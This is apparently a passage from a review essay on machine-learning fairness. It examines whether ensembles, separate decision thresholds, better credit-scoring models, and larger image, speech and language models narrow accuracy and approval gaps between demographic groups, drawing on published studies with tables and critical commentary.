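A third study provides a partial check because it measures accuracy for protected groups. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker (who also co-wrote *FAIR-Ensemble*) and colleagues (2025) trained 20 ResNet50 networks to detect cloudy areas in the lungs on CheXpert X-rays. They kept one X-ray per patient, started from equal numbers of men and women with and without the condition, then varied the proportion of each sex in the training data. With a slightly unbalanced mix, a single network was less accurate for women. An ensemble of 20 improved accuracy for women by 4.4%, more than for men.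 The gap between the sexes was smallest with three networks. With more networks, accuracy became higher for women than for men, and the gap began to grow again.

Averaging several models can narrow an accuracy gap between protected groups, or even reverse it. On the same collection of X-rays, Schweighofer and colleagues found that the ensemble changed the gaps between men and women by at most 0.1 points. The two results are compatible because the networks were trained to detect different things, the training data had a different mix of patients, and only one of the studies compared accuracy.

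Claucich and colleagues also ran simulations in which they controlled why each group was hard to classify. In one, men supplied 20% of the training data, and 40% of the women's training labels were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 75.3% with one network to 78.3% with an ensemble. Men, the worse-served group, gained about five points, and the gap fell from 1.9 points to almost nothing. The worse-served group's relative improvement grew as its task became harder.

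The design of these simulations favours averaging. Single networks scored around 75% on both sexes, which would have been impossible for women if 40% of their test labels had also been wrong. The wrong labels were therefore only in the training data, where they made the networks' errors more variable. Averaging can remove that kind of error. If the women's outcomes had also been unpredictable in the test data, much of their error would have been irreducible noise, which averaging cannot remove.

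In the simulations, when the women's task was harder, accuracy was highest and the gap smallest when the training set had more women than men rather than equal numbers. An ensemble's effect on a group can therefore depend on decisions the developer made before training the first network.

The measure doesn't explain the whole disagreement. In Ko and colleagues' test on hair colour, the large gain for blond men was a rise in their true positive rate, so the equal opportunity difference must have narrowed unless blond women gained at least as much. Schweighofer and colleagues' ensembles also narrowed the gap between younger and older people when predicting sex. Comparing decision rates across protected groups can thus give either answer. This fits the third view best, that averaging removes errors that vary between networks, and which group benefits more depends on which has more of those errors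 and of which type.

### Separate thresholds for each group

A classifier with two possible answers normally predicts "positive" when it estimates the probability of that answer to be above 0.5. Schweighofer and colleagues tested a remedy called Hardt post-processing, which gives each group its own threshold. The developer uses a separate set of labelled examples to find the thresholds that give the highest accuracy while keeping the chosen fairness gap below a limit. For example, lowering women's threshold to 0.4 would turn some of their negative predictions into positive ones, without retraining any network.

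Choosing a separate threshold for each group works well with ensembles because they are better calibrated, meaning their probabilities are closer to the actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives cases a 70% chance of being positive, about 70% of them are. For single networks predicting age, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gave similar accuracy, and the best value varied widely between runs. Probably few cases had probabilities in that range, so moving the threshold changed few predictions. The ensembles had a clear best threshold for each group, and it was nearly the same in every run.

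The table shows four results with the limit set at five points. For CheXpert, accuracy means balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates.

| Task and gap | Ensemble before: accuracy, gap | Ensemble after: accuracy, gap | Single network after: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, age by sex, statistical parity | 81.6%, 19.4 | 81.8%, 5.7 | 78.9%, 5.6 |
| CheXpert, by age, equal opportunity | 78.6%, 18.2 | 79.8%, 5.2 | 78.9%, 6.3 |
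| UTKFace, age by sex, statistical parity | 79.6%, 31.3 | 79.5%, 21.1 | 77.7%, 20.2 |
| UTKFace, race by age, statistical parity | 84.3%, 13.2 | 85.6%, 14.9 | 81.6%, 11.8 |

On FairFace, Schweighofer and colleagues removed most of the gap without reducing accuracy, whereas a single network's accuracy fell by half a point. The first two rows support their conclusion that a developer can keep the ensemble's accuracy and undo the harm to fairness. The remedy worked much less well on UTKFace because they had chosen the thresholds on FairFace photographs, and in the last row the gap grew. A lender whose applicants change over time would face the same problem and have to check the thresholds regularly.

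The method can also widen a small gap. When predicting race on FairFace, the ensemble had a statistical parity difference of 3.6 points between age groups. With a limit of five, the procedure could trade some of that equality for accuracy, and the difference rose to 5.2.

Giving the networks unequal weights worked less well. Schweighofer and colleagues tried 2,000 random sets of weights, and on the X-rays many of them were both fairer and more accurate than a plain average. But the weights that looked best on validation data did no better on the test data, and favouring the fairest networks gave erratic results.

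The main obstacle to separate thresholds is often legal, because a man and a woman with the same predicted probability can receive different decisions based only on their sex. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. US credit rules also bar lenders from considering an applicant's race or sex, though they leave some room for using age. In Britain, treating someone less favourably because of their sex or race is direct discrimination under the Equality Act, and a good motive is generally no defence. Separate thresholds are more accepted in medicine, where doctors already use different haemoglobin levels to diagnose anaemia in men and women.

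One can reasonably defend using a separate threshold for each group as fair, by arguing that a single threshold isn't neutral when the model makes different mistakes about each group. The practice is still unlawful where a statute rules it out.

### Making each network fair first

Rystrøm and colleagues raise two practical objections to separate thresholds. An image does not come with a label for the patient's group, and choosing reliable thresholds takes a large set of examples that the developer can't use for training. Setting aside that many examples is hardest for small groups, some of which had fewer than 100 positive cases in the study's medical data.

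Their alternative is to make each network fair before combining them. All the members share one pretrained network that turns an image into features, and each adds its own small classifier. The developer trains each classifier on a different part of the data, then uses the rest to adjust it, for instance until every group's true positive rate is at least 70%. The held-out part differs between members, so the ensemble as a whole learns from all the data. The ensemble combines the members' predictions by vote. Each classifier also learns to predict the patient's group from the image, and the adjustment builds that prediction into the final score, so the hospital doesn't have to supply a group label. But the network still infers the group, so this may not satisfy a law against using group membership.

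A model can satisfy equal opportunity by doing equally badly for everyone, but it can't meet a minimum rate that way. Because of sampling error, the developer has to aim above the minimum. If a group has 100 positive cases for adjustment and another 100 for testing, Rystrøm and colleagues' formula implies a target of about 62% to be 95% confident that the rate on the test cases exceeds 50%. They report better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than existing methods on three medical imaging datasets.

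## Whether better credit models help minority borrowers

Research on credit offers support for each of the three views. Three teams of economists have used large sets of American credit records to compare ways of predicting default. One concluded that Black and Hispanic borrowers benefit less than others from a better model, another that a better model can do little to improve the poor predictions for minority borrowers, and the third that minority borrowers benefit more than most.

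### From logistic regression to a random forest

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used data on more than nine million US mortgages issued from 2009 to 2013 to compare two models that predict which borrowers will fall at least 90 days behind on their payments within three years. The old model was a logistic regression and the new one was a random forest, and neither used race. The random forest was more accurate for every group, but switching to it lowered the predicted risk for a smaller share of Black and Hispanic borrowers than of white and Asian borrowers.

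One possible reason is flexibility. Logistic regression gives each feature a fixed weight, whereas a random forest can learn, for example, that a low credit score matters more when the deposit is small. If Black and Hispanic borrowers have that combination more often, the forest will rate more of them as risky, even if it cannot infer their race. The other possible reason is what the researchers call triangulation, in which the forest may infer a borrower's race from a combination of other features and use it to predict default. That would bypass the ban on lenders considering race.

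To separate the effect of inferring race from that of flexibility, Fuster and colleagues added race to the logistic regression. If the forest's advantage came from inferring race, the regression should then have matched much of it. Race accounted for 8% or less of the gain in accuracy, and they attribute the rest to flexibility. The split depends on whether one adds race before or after switching to the forest, but in a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, they write that the order does not affect their overall conclusion.

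Researchers can add race before or after switching from logistic regression to a forest, but neither order completely rules out triangulation, in which the forest infers race from other features. A logistic regression that includes race as one more feature can only use it to raise or lower a whole group's predicted risk, so it misses any benefit from weighing the other features differently for each group. And if a forest gains little when researchers add race, it may already have inferred race from the other features.

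The researchers then simulated how lenders would use the predictions. According to the VoxEU summary, the effects on borrowers' interest rates were strongly unequal, but disadvantaged groups gained better access to mortgages. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, the old model gives everyone in a group the same predicted risk of default, and the lender rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 12%.

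| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Old predicted risk | 10% for everyone | 15% for everyone |
| New predicted risk | 5% for 80 people, 30% for 20 | 5% for 60 people, 30% for 40 |
| People whose predicted risk falls | 80 | 60 |
| Approved under the old model | 100 | 0 |
| Approved under the new model | 80 | 60 |

If the lender approved everyone and charged according to risk, the new model would make loans cheaper for 80 people in A and 60 in B. If the lender instead applies a fixed risk limit, B's approvals rise from 0 to 60 and A's fall from 100 to 80. Better predictions spread people's estimated risks further above and below their group's average. That raises approvals in a group the lender had mostly rejected and can reduce them in a group it had mostly accepted.

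The results of the simulated approvals may not hold for people whom lenders actually turned down, because everyone in the data had already obtained a mortgage.

### Thin credit files

The models in *Predictably Unequal?* used each borrower's credit score as an input, so they could do little about weaknesses in the score. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) examined the VantageScore 3.0 credit score. They linked records from TransUnion, a credit bureau, to other data on the same people, and used names and addresses to estimate who belonged to an ethnic or racial minority.

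Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether each applicant, accepted or rejected, fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, in the next two years. They measured accuracy by AUC (also called AUROC), which measures how well the score ranks people who kept up with payments above those who defaulted. AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

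The accuracy gap could come from the model or from the data. If a shared model has mostly learned the majority's pattern, training separate models or giving the smaller group more weight should narrow the gap. If minority applicants' files contain less information, changing the model can't supply the missing information.

Blattner and Nelson tested the first possibility by training their own models on 364,979 applicants, 22.9% of them from minorities. They used a logistic regression with 35 features, and a random forest and boosted trees with 219. All three were less accurate for minority and low-income applicants. Training a separate model for each group or giving the groups equal weight made almost no difference to the gap.

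Default seems to follow much the same pattern in both groups. The separate models relied on similar features in similar ways. Logistic regression was also worse at inferring group membership than the other two methods, yet it gained no more from separate models. This suggests that the result isn't explained by the models having already inferred each borrower's group, the same difficulty that arises with triangulation.

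The score's accuracy varied a great deal with the contents of the credit file. Its AUC was 0.72 for people with thin files of only one or two accounts, and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. It was 0.82 for people who had never defaulted and 0.72 for those with a serious past default. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have thin files, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default.

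Blattner and Nelson estimated how much these differences matter by sorting applicants into nine types, based on how thick their file was, whether it included a mortgage, and whether they had defaulted before. They gave each type a single AUC for all applicants, then averaged the AUCs, weighted by each group's mix of types. The average was 0.025 lower for minority applicants, or 46% of the actual gap of 0.054. For low-income applicants, the share was 53%. These estimates are rough because a group's AUC is not an average of the AUCs for its parts.

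The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit reports often leave out, did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income people may have less stable incomes, which would make past behaviour a poorer guide to a first default.

This fits the third view, because much of the error looks like noise. But the study is less informative about what a much more accurate model would do. Its machine-learning models performed about as well as the commercial score, so none of its tests involved a large improvement in overall accuracy.

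### How much access better information would buy

Blattner and Nelson also estimated how many more people would get a mortgage if the score were equally precise for everyone. To do this, they needed to know how well lenders can judge applicants' risk. If a lender's information were useless, a borrower who barely qualified would be no riskier than its average borrower, so the difference in risk between the two shows how much the lender knows.

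American regulators regularly check whether banks are lending enough in poorer areas, and banks approve more applicants shortly before a check. The default rate on those extra loans shows how risky borrowers at the margin of approval are. The researchers combined this rate with data on credit scores and approvals, and estimated that the standard deviation of the score's error is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

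Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. Making credit scores as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else would raise their approval rate by 8 percentage points and remove about half the gap. Nearly half of that increase would come from approving applicants whom lenders had rejected because the score overstated their risk.

For low-income applicants, the same change would raise approvals by only 0.8 points, even though the score's accuracy gap is larger for them. This is partly because lenders would also stop approving some people who were riskier than they looked. The estimate for this group is less certain, because the increase in lending before a check was statistically weaker. Still, it suggests that making scores much more accurate for a group doesn't necessarily give that group much more access to credit.

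Rejection also helps keep credit files thin, because people who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one. Blattner and Nelson therefore warn that unequal access to credit can lead to differences in how accurately models predict risk for different groups later. They argue that disadvantaged groups may need new ways to generate credit data.

### A new model against a commercial score

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), however, argue in *Credit Scores* that machine learning can overcome poor data. They used records from another credit bureau, Experian, covering a nationally representative panel of a million households from 2004 to 2015. Their model combines a neural network with boosted trees and uses 79 features from credit reports. It predicts whether someone will be at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years, the same outcome commercial scores aim to predict.

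The commercial score had an average AUC of about 85%, compared with about 91% for the new model. Albanesi and Vamossy also found that the score put 41% of people in a risk category that didn't match their actual chance of default. It misplaced 26% of people in Superprime, the safest category, and 70% of those in Near Prime, a riskier one.

Accuracy improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers. The researchers attribute this to the new model's better predictions for people with thin files, few types of credit or a past default. Young and low-income borrowers also moved up the ranking, as did minority borrowers in most cases. The rise was clearest among people who did not later default.

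Albanesi and Vamossy's explanation is that the commercial score penalises short credit histories and recent applications for credit too heavily. Length of credit history accounts for 15% of the variation in the commercial score but 8% of the variation in the new model's rankings. For new credit, the figures are 10% and 5%. The comparison is loose because the commercial figures come from marketing material.

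If lenders approved the same number of people as before, strictly by rank, some loans would shift to borrowers who moved up from those they overtook. Albanesi and Vamossy therefore conclude that better scoring could make access to credit more equal. But a higher rank helps only people who cross a lender's cut-off, and lenders often consider other information.

Albanesi and Vamossy retrained the new model for each quarter, using data from two years earlier, but they don't know what period the commercial score's developers used. The score became notably less accurate during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, while the new model's accuracy remained stable. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from fresher data rather than from machine learning. Comparing the new model with a logistic regression retrained just as often would have shown how much.

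### Better predictions with the same approval gap

In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (2022), Meursault, Moulton and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia trained a logistic regression and boosted trees on the same two-year blocks of credit records and tested both on later years, up to 2019. They compared people by neighbourhood income instead of race, with one group living in poorer neighbourhoods and the other elsewhere. They counted a neighbourhood as poorer if its median income was less than 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area.

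The boosted trees were more accurate in both kinds of neighbourhood, but both models were less accurate in the poorer ones. The Philadelphia Fed's public summary of the research, *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, states that "more advanced models are not necessarily fairer."

Meursault and colleagues then simulated a lender that approves everyone above the most profitable cut-off. With boosted trees, the lender approved 91% of creditworthy people in better-off neighbourhoods and 85% in poorer ones, a gap of about 6 points. With logistic regression, the gap was about 7 points. But the first gap was measured on the model's training data and the second on new data, so the difference between them doesn't show the effect of the better model.

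A gap in approval rates, like a gap in accuracy, narrows only if the disadvantaged group gains more than the other group. To close a 7-point gap, a new model would have to correct seven more mistaken rejections per 100 creditworthy people in poorer areas than elsewhere.

The Philadelphia researchers closed the gap by lowering the approval cut-off for poorer neighbourhoods until creditworthy people there were as likely to get a loan as those elsewhere. With boosted trees, this reduced the lender's simulated profit, defined as the number of good loans minus four times the number of bad ones, by about 0.6%. The lender still made slightly more with boosted trees and two cut-offs than with logistic regression and a single cut-off (just under 995 compared with just under 990, on a scale where the highest profit is 1,000).

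The lower cut-off also harmed some borrowers. In poorer neighbourhoods, the share of people who would get a loan and repay it rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, but the share who would get one and default rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. The Philadelphia Fed notes that a default can lead to aggressive debt collection or court action and make it harder to borrow again.

Those shares also suggest that the original gap was wider than six points. About 86% of people in these neighbourhoods who were up to date with their debts went on to avoid default, so an extra 9.6% of the population getting and repaying loans means the approval rate for creditworthy people rose by about 11 points. That rise would be far too large if the gap had been only six points.

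The updated abstract of *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* keeps the study's main finding that machine learning identifies creditworthy people better in every group but is still more accurate for the majority. It also concludes that the benefits of machine learning to lenders outweigh the cost of separate cut-offs. Meursault and colleagues published the study in a policy journal in 2025.

### Why the conclusions differ

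| Study | People | Models compared | Result for disadvantaged groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuster and colleagues | Borrowers who got a mortgage | Logistic regression and random forest | Less likely to gain a lower predicted risk, but better access in simulations |
| Blattner and Nelson | Mortgage applicants, including those rejected | Shared and separate models, simple and advanced | Accuracy gap almost unchanged |
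| Albanesi and Vamossy | People with a credit file | Commercial score and a new machine-learning model | Larger gains in accuracy, and usually a higher rank |
| Meursault and colleagues | People with a credit file who were not already in default | Logistic regression and boosted trees | More accurate predictions, but gaps in accuracy and approvals remain |

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate accuracy within a group from the group's rank relative to other borrowers. Suppose a credit bureau added 30 points to every minority applicant's score. Many more of them would clear a lender's cut-off, but the AUC among minority applicants would stay the same because their order relative to one another would not change. Blattner and Nelson point out that AUC is largely unaffected when a score is too high or too low for a whole group. So the commercial score could have ranked young and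 minority borrowers too low, as Albanesi and Vamossy found, and correcting this could improve their access to credit without making it easier to tell which of them will default.

Who benefits also depends on the model being replaced. A commercial score may contain mistakes that any newly trained model would correct, and if those mistakes fall mainly on disadvantaged groups, these groups will gain most from the switch. A lender that already uses a recently trained logistic regression has fewer such mistakes to correct. The Philadelphia comparison is closer to this second case, and the gap remained.

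Differences in which borrowers the studies included may explain even more. Meursault and colleagues left out anyone already at least 90 days behind on a debt, which they describe as standard practice among credit modellers, whereas Albanesi and Vamossy kept such people in. Before the exclusion, these people made up nearly 60% of everyone in the Philadelphia data who would be in default during the next two years. Their defaults are easy to predict, because more than nine in ten remain in default or default again, but few lenders would consider giving them a new loan.

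These people were also about 22% of the population in poorer neighbourhoods and 12% elsewhere. A model that recognised them better could show its largest gains among poorer people without judging realistic applicants any better. It is uncertain whether this happened in Albanesi and Vamossy's data, because the commercial score could also use the missed payments on these people's files.

The studies also identify minority borrowers differently. Blattner and Nelson estimated each person's race or ethnicity from their name and address. Albanesi and Vamossy's records include each person's zip code but not their race, so their results for minorities depend on where people live. A model could improve predictions for a mostly Black area while helping its white residents more than its Black residents.

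None of this fully reconciles Albanesi and Vamossy with Blattner and Nelson, because Albanesi and Vamossy report larger gains in accuracy, as well as in rank, for people with thin files. Researchers could settle the matter by testing the newer model on the earlier study's mortgage applicants, excluding anyone already in default, and comparing it with a logistic regression trained on the same data. If only the newer model narrowed the accuracy gap, that would mean thin files contain useful information that simpler methods miss.

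## Whether larger and newer models narrow the gaps

Developers of image, speech and language software mostly improve their models by scaling them up. They can add parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which gives a model more capacity and reduces bias. They can train it on more examples, which reduces variance. Or they can widen the coverage of the training data to include places, people or accents that the old data mostly left out, which raises data density where it was low. A new release often combines all three changes.

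### Household photographs from around the world

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models on two collections of photographs of household objects. DollarStreet has 38,000 photographs from 54 countries, and GeoDE has 61,000 from six regions of the world. People photographed and labelled their own surroundings for both collections. The researchers ordered the models by accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs that the field has long used to measure progress. They then compared accuracy for Europe, the best-served region, with accuracy for Africa, the worst-served.

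As models' ImageNet accuracy rose, their accuracy on DollarStreet's European photographs increased almost twice as fast as on its African ones. The gap between the two regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. On GeoDE, accuracy improved at similar rates for both regions, and a model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict its gap.

Most of the tripling in the gap seems to have happened among fairly weak models. The best version of CLIP, a model that learns from captioned photographs, had a gap of 17.0 points on DollarStreet, so the weakest models' gap must have been below about six. The older ResNets already averaged 14.5 points.

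A model with low accuracy for every group can't have a large accuracy gap between groups. Suppose a weak model recognises 2% of objects in African homes and 6% in European ones, and a better model recognises 12% and 29%. The gap grows from 4 percentage points to 17. The first gap was small only because the weak model recognised so few objects in either place, but the gains are still uneven, at 10 points for Africa and 23 for Europe.

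Some of the DollarStreet gap may come from the scoring. To test models trained on ImageNet, Richards and colleagues matched each DollarStreet label to an ImageNet class. For a photograph labelled "washing clothes/cleaning", the right answer was "washing machine". A model that recognised a bucket of laundry would therefore be marked wrong, and such cases are probably more common in poorer homes. The label matching can't explain the gap for CLIP, which chose among DollarStreet's own labels.

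Neither more training images nor more parameters reduced the gap, though the results varied too much to show a clear trend. Retraining on representative photographs did reduce it. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a model trained on ImageNet, using photographs from DollarStreet, then tested it on other DollarStreet photographs and on the 20 kinds of object that GeoDE shares with DollarStreet.

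| Test | Accuracy before → after | Gap between regions before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 23.5% → 76.8% | 17.1 → 5.5 points |
| GeoDE | 65.4% → 77.0% | 4.9 → 1.6 points |

The gap fell by about two-thirds on both DollarStreet and GeoDE. Much of the improvement on DollarStreet probably came from learning how that collection labels things. The GeoDE result is better evidence because the model had not trained on that collection. It suggests that the earlier layers already captured much of the information needed to recognise objects in African homes, but that the last layer had not learned to use it.

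### A billion unfiltered photographs

Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion a year earlier in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, using a smaller version of DollarStreet. They compared several ways of training one network design with 700 million parameters. The baseline learned from 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs. The most accurate version learned from a billion random, unfiltered Instagram photographs without labels, by grouping different crops of the same picture.

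The Instagram model recognised more objects than the baseline in every region and every income band. Its relative improvement was larger in the lower income bands, and generally for the groups that the models served worst. But success rates still differed by about 25 percentage points between low-income and high-income homes, and by about 20 between Africa and Europe.

Both studies' findings can hold, because the gap between rich and poor homes can widen even when poor homes see the larger relative improvement. If the success rate rose from 40% to 50% in poor homes and from 65% to 78% in rich ones, poor homes would have the larger relative gain (25% against 20%), but the gap would grow from 25 percentage points to 28. Richards and colleagues' 98 models also included three from the same Instagram-trained family.

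Region and income overlap closely in the household data. Of the 63 African households, 37 were in the lowest income band, while none of the 34 European households were. The gap between Europe and Africa may therefore be partly a gap between rich and poor.

Goyal and colleagues also varied the amount of data. A model trained on a million Instagram photographs did slightly worse on DollarStreet than one trained the same way on ImageNet, which is about as large. Most of the improvement came as the number of photographs grew from 32 million to a billion.

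In another test, the models searched a collection for the faces most similar to a given one, and the researchers checked whether the results had the same gender. The baseline's precision was 25 points lower for women than for men. The Instagram model reached about 95% for men and for lighter-skinned women, but was about 10 points lower for darker-skinned women. Training on 32 million photographs worked nearly as well in this test as training on a billion.

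Larger networks helped mainly when they were trained on many photographs. Going from the smallest network to the largest raised precision for darker-skinned women by about 15 points with a billion photographs, but made little difference or worsened the results with a million. Among models trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, the larger ones tended to give people harmful labels, such as the names of animals, more often. Goyal and colleagues tested only one model in each setting, so small differences could be due to chance.

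### Speech recognition

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings in various English accents. They measured word error rate, the number of words a system transcribes incorrectly, omits or adds, divided by the number spoken. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error.

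The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points across the eight sets, and it shrank significantly over time in only two. In one of those two, which covers accents of Britain and Ireland, the most recent releases widened the gap again. With only 16 systems, slow progress could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the results for the other six sets don't rule out slow progress there.

Later systems were sometimes much worse than earlier ones, especially for minority accents. When a later system did worse on one list of short sentences, the error rate rose by an average of 14.1 points for speakers with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, and 2.7 points for speakers with a mainstream American accent. The largest increase came with MMS, which Meta released in 2023 to cover more than 1,000 languages. Its error rate for Nkore speakers was 65 points higher than that of the previous system in the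 series.

The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Metzger and colleagues chose the accent with the highest average error, and a single system that does very badly on an accent raises both its average error and the size of its setbacks. The systems also came from different developers, so few users would have moved from each one to the next.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, compared different sizes of the same system. They tested for ethnicity gaps with recordings of Americans reading from a common set of prompts, and for accent gaps with separate recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The table shows word error rates in percent. The last row compares OpenAI's largest Whisper model with a newer system.

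| Change of model | Black speakers | White speakers | Indian accent | US accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, small → large-v3 | 18.6 → 10.2 | 10.5 → 9.4 | 17.6 → 19.0 | 11.5 → 7.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR, 0.6 → 1.7 billion parameters | 11.0 → 8.5 | 3.0 → 2.8 | 11.1 → 7.8 | 7.5 → 5.8 |
| Granite-Speech, 2 → 8 billion parameters | 13.4 → 12.1 | 10.0 → 7.6 | 10.4 → 12.9 | 8.3 → 10.6 |
| Whisper large-v3 → Qwen3-ASR, 1.7 billion | 10.2 → 8.5 | 9.4 → 2.8 | 19.0 → 7.8 | 7.5 → 5.8 |

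Black speakers gained more than white speakers from the larger versions of Whisper and Qwen3-ASR, but less from the larger Granite-Speech. Switching from Whisper to Qwen3-ASR cut the error rate by 6.6 points for white speakers and 1.7 for Black speakers, so the gap between them grew from 0.8 points to 5.7. The same switch reduced the gap between Indian and US accents from 11.5 points to 2.0, so someone who checked only race or only accent would misjudge the update.

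Whisper's largest version did worse than the small one on Indian accents because it added many more words that nobody had said, often by repeating a phrase over and over. These additions rose from 3.2% to 9.6% of the words spoken. With US accents, they were only about 1%. The largest version misrecognised fewer of the Indian speakers' words (8.3% against 12.9%), but the increase in added words outweighed that improvement.

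Ginjala and colleagues also found that an inaccurate system can look fair when error rates are compared as ratios. Of the nine models they tested, Wav2Vec2, the oldest design, had the smallest ratio between the highest and lowest error rates among ethnic groups. But it got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong and 26.3% of white speakers', the largest percentage-point gap between those two groups for any of the models.

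### Heart rates and chest X-rays

In medicine, Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025), in *FairTune*, studied models that estimate heart rate, as a smartwatch does, from changes in light as blood pulses under the skin. They started with models trained on intensive-care recordings, in four sizes from 19 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each one further on recordings from hospital monitors, wrist sensors or a phone camera, then tested it on recordings from a different source.

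The table compares the smallest and largest models. All figures are in beats per minute, and the gap is the difference between the average errors for men and women.

| Trained on → tested on | Average error, smallest → largest | Gap, smallest → largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital → phone | 18.7 → 16.2 | 4.93 → 2.65 |
| Phone → wrist | 17.6 to 18.1 at all sizes | 6.99 → 6.71 |
| Phone → hospital | 24.7 to 25.0 at all sizes | 0.85 → 0.81 |
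| Wrist → phone | 19.2 → 15.9 | 2.36 → 2.64 |
| Wrist → hospital | 24.7 → 26.7 | 0.80 → 1.27 |
| Hospital → wrist | 35.0 → 41.6 | 6.75 → 7.57 |

The gap narrowed in three cases and widened in three. In the two cases where the larger model was clearly more accurate, the gap narrowed in one and widened slightly in the other, from 2.36 to 2.64. That increase is well within the variation between repeated runs of the smallest model.

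These models worked badly on recordings from an unfamiliar source. In the phone recordings, the middle half of women's heart rates lay between 70 and 83, and the middle half of men's between 67 and 87. Guessing 76 for everyone would probably have given a smaller average error on those recordings than any of the models tested, so the results may not apply to models accurate enough to use.

Training data can change which sex a model is less accurate for. Tested on the same phone recordings, the smallest model was less accurate for women after training on hospital data and for men after training on wrist data. Women supplied most of the recordings in both training sets, so their share of the data doesn't explain the reversal.

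But changing the training data doesn't always help. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared chest X-ray models built on many encoders, the parts of models that turn images into features. Within a hospital, the models' ability to rank patients did not differ significantly between racial groups. Their false positive rates differed, though, when every group had the same decision threshold. This was true for medical and general-purpose encoders, and even for encoders trained on racially balanced X-rays.

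*Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) also reports that two X-ray models did worse on largely the same patient groups. Scores were about 5% lower for patients in their twenties and thirties, the two youngest and least represented age groups.

### Dialects in language models

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave eight language models about 1,200 questions on algorithms, logic, mathematics and planning, each with a version in Standard American English and a version in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The table gives average accuracy across the four subjects when the models reasoned step by step.

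| Model family, smaller → larger | Standard English | AAVE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1% → 91.1% | 86.7% → 88.0% | 3.4 → 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 63.9% → 66.7% | 59.7% → 65.1% | 4.2 → 1.6 |
| Llama 3 | 55.9% → 73.7% | 50.2% → 69.3% | 5.7 → 4.4 |
| Qwen 3 | 81.1% → 92.3% | 79.6% → 87.9% | 1.5 → 4.4 |

Every model was less accurate in AAVE. The larger model had a smaller gap in three families and a larger gap in Qwen. The same was true when the models answered without reasoning first. The change for GPT-5.5 was small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

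In the table, Qwen's gap widens with model size only because of the planning questions. On these, the smaller model did 5.8 points better in AAVE, while the larger one did 6.3 points worse. The average gap on the other three subjects hardly changed, from 3.9 points to 3.8.

Llama's results suggest that scaling can widen a gap while a model is starting to master a task and narrow it once the model has nearly mastered it. On planning, accuracy in standard English rose from 9.8% to 48.0% with the larger model, and the gap between dialects grew from 5.8 points to 11.1. On mathematics, where the larger model scored around 90% in both dialects, the gap shrank from 11.3 points to 2.0.

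Yang then looked for differences between the dialects at each stage of building and using a language model:

- **Splitting the text.** A tokenizer divides text into the short pieces that a model reads. Seven tokenizers needed an average of 0.07 more pieces per word for tweets in AAVE. But when Yang fed nine models single characters instead, the accuracy gap widened for five and narrowed for four. The way a tokenizer splits a question therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause, although these models had all learned from text split in the usual way.
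- **Pretraining.** At this stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. All nine models, which had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, found the AAVE questions harder to predict. Yang also calculated how training on each question would change a model's parameters, and scored the similarity of these changes, with 1 meaning the same direction. The average was 0.35 for the two versions of one question, but 0.57 for unrelated questions in standard English.
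- **Learning from feedback.** Developers often use a reward model, which scores answers, to train a language model further. Eight of ten reward models scored the two dialects differently. On average, they favoured standard English on algorithm questions and AAVE on logic and planning, so they would not push consistently towards closing the gap.
- **Answering questions.** Rewriting questions in AAVE reduced accuracy by 3.1 points on average, whereas adding typing errors or translating them into another language cost 1.2 points at most.

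Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up across all the stages. The pretraining result is weaker than it looks because the unrelated questions came from the same benchmark, whose shared instructions and phrasing may have made the questions' effects on the model more alike. Yang also didn't train any models, so the study doesn't establish which stage causes the lower accuracy.

*CultureForest* (2026) tested what language models know about social norms in different countries. Larger models scored higher on average, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served countries or regions did not shrink, and it grew on questions of medium difficulty. Letting the models reason for longer raised the average slightly but widened the gap on easy and medium questions.

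### Capacity, quantity and coverage

The evidence is strongest for coverage. Richards and colleagues cut the regional gap by two-thirds while leaving the model's size and almost all of its parameters unchanged. Of their 98 models, DINOv2 had the smallest gap on GeoDE, at 2.5 points. It is a medium-sized model whose developers had curated its training data, though its gap on DollarStreet was still large.

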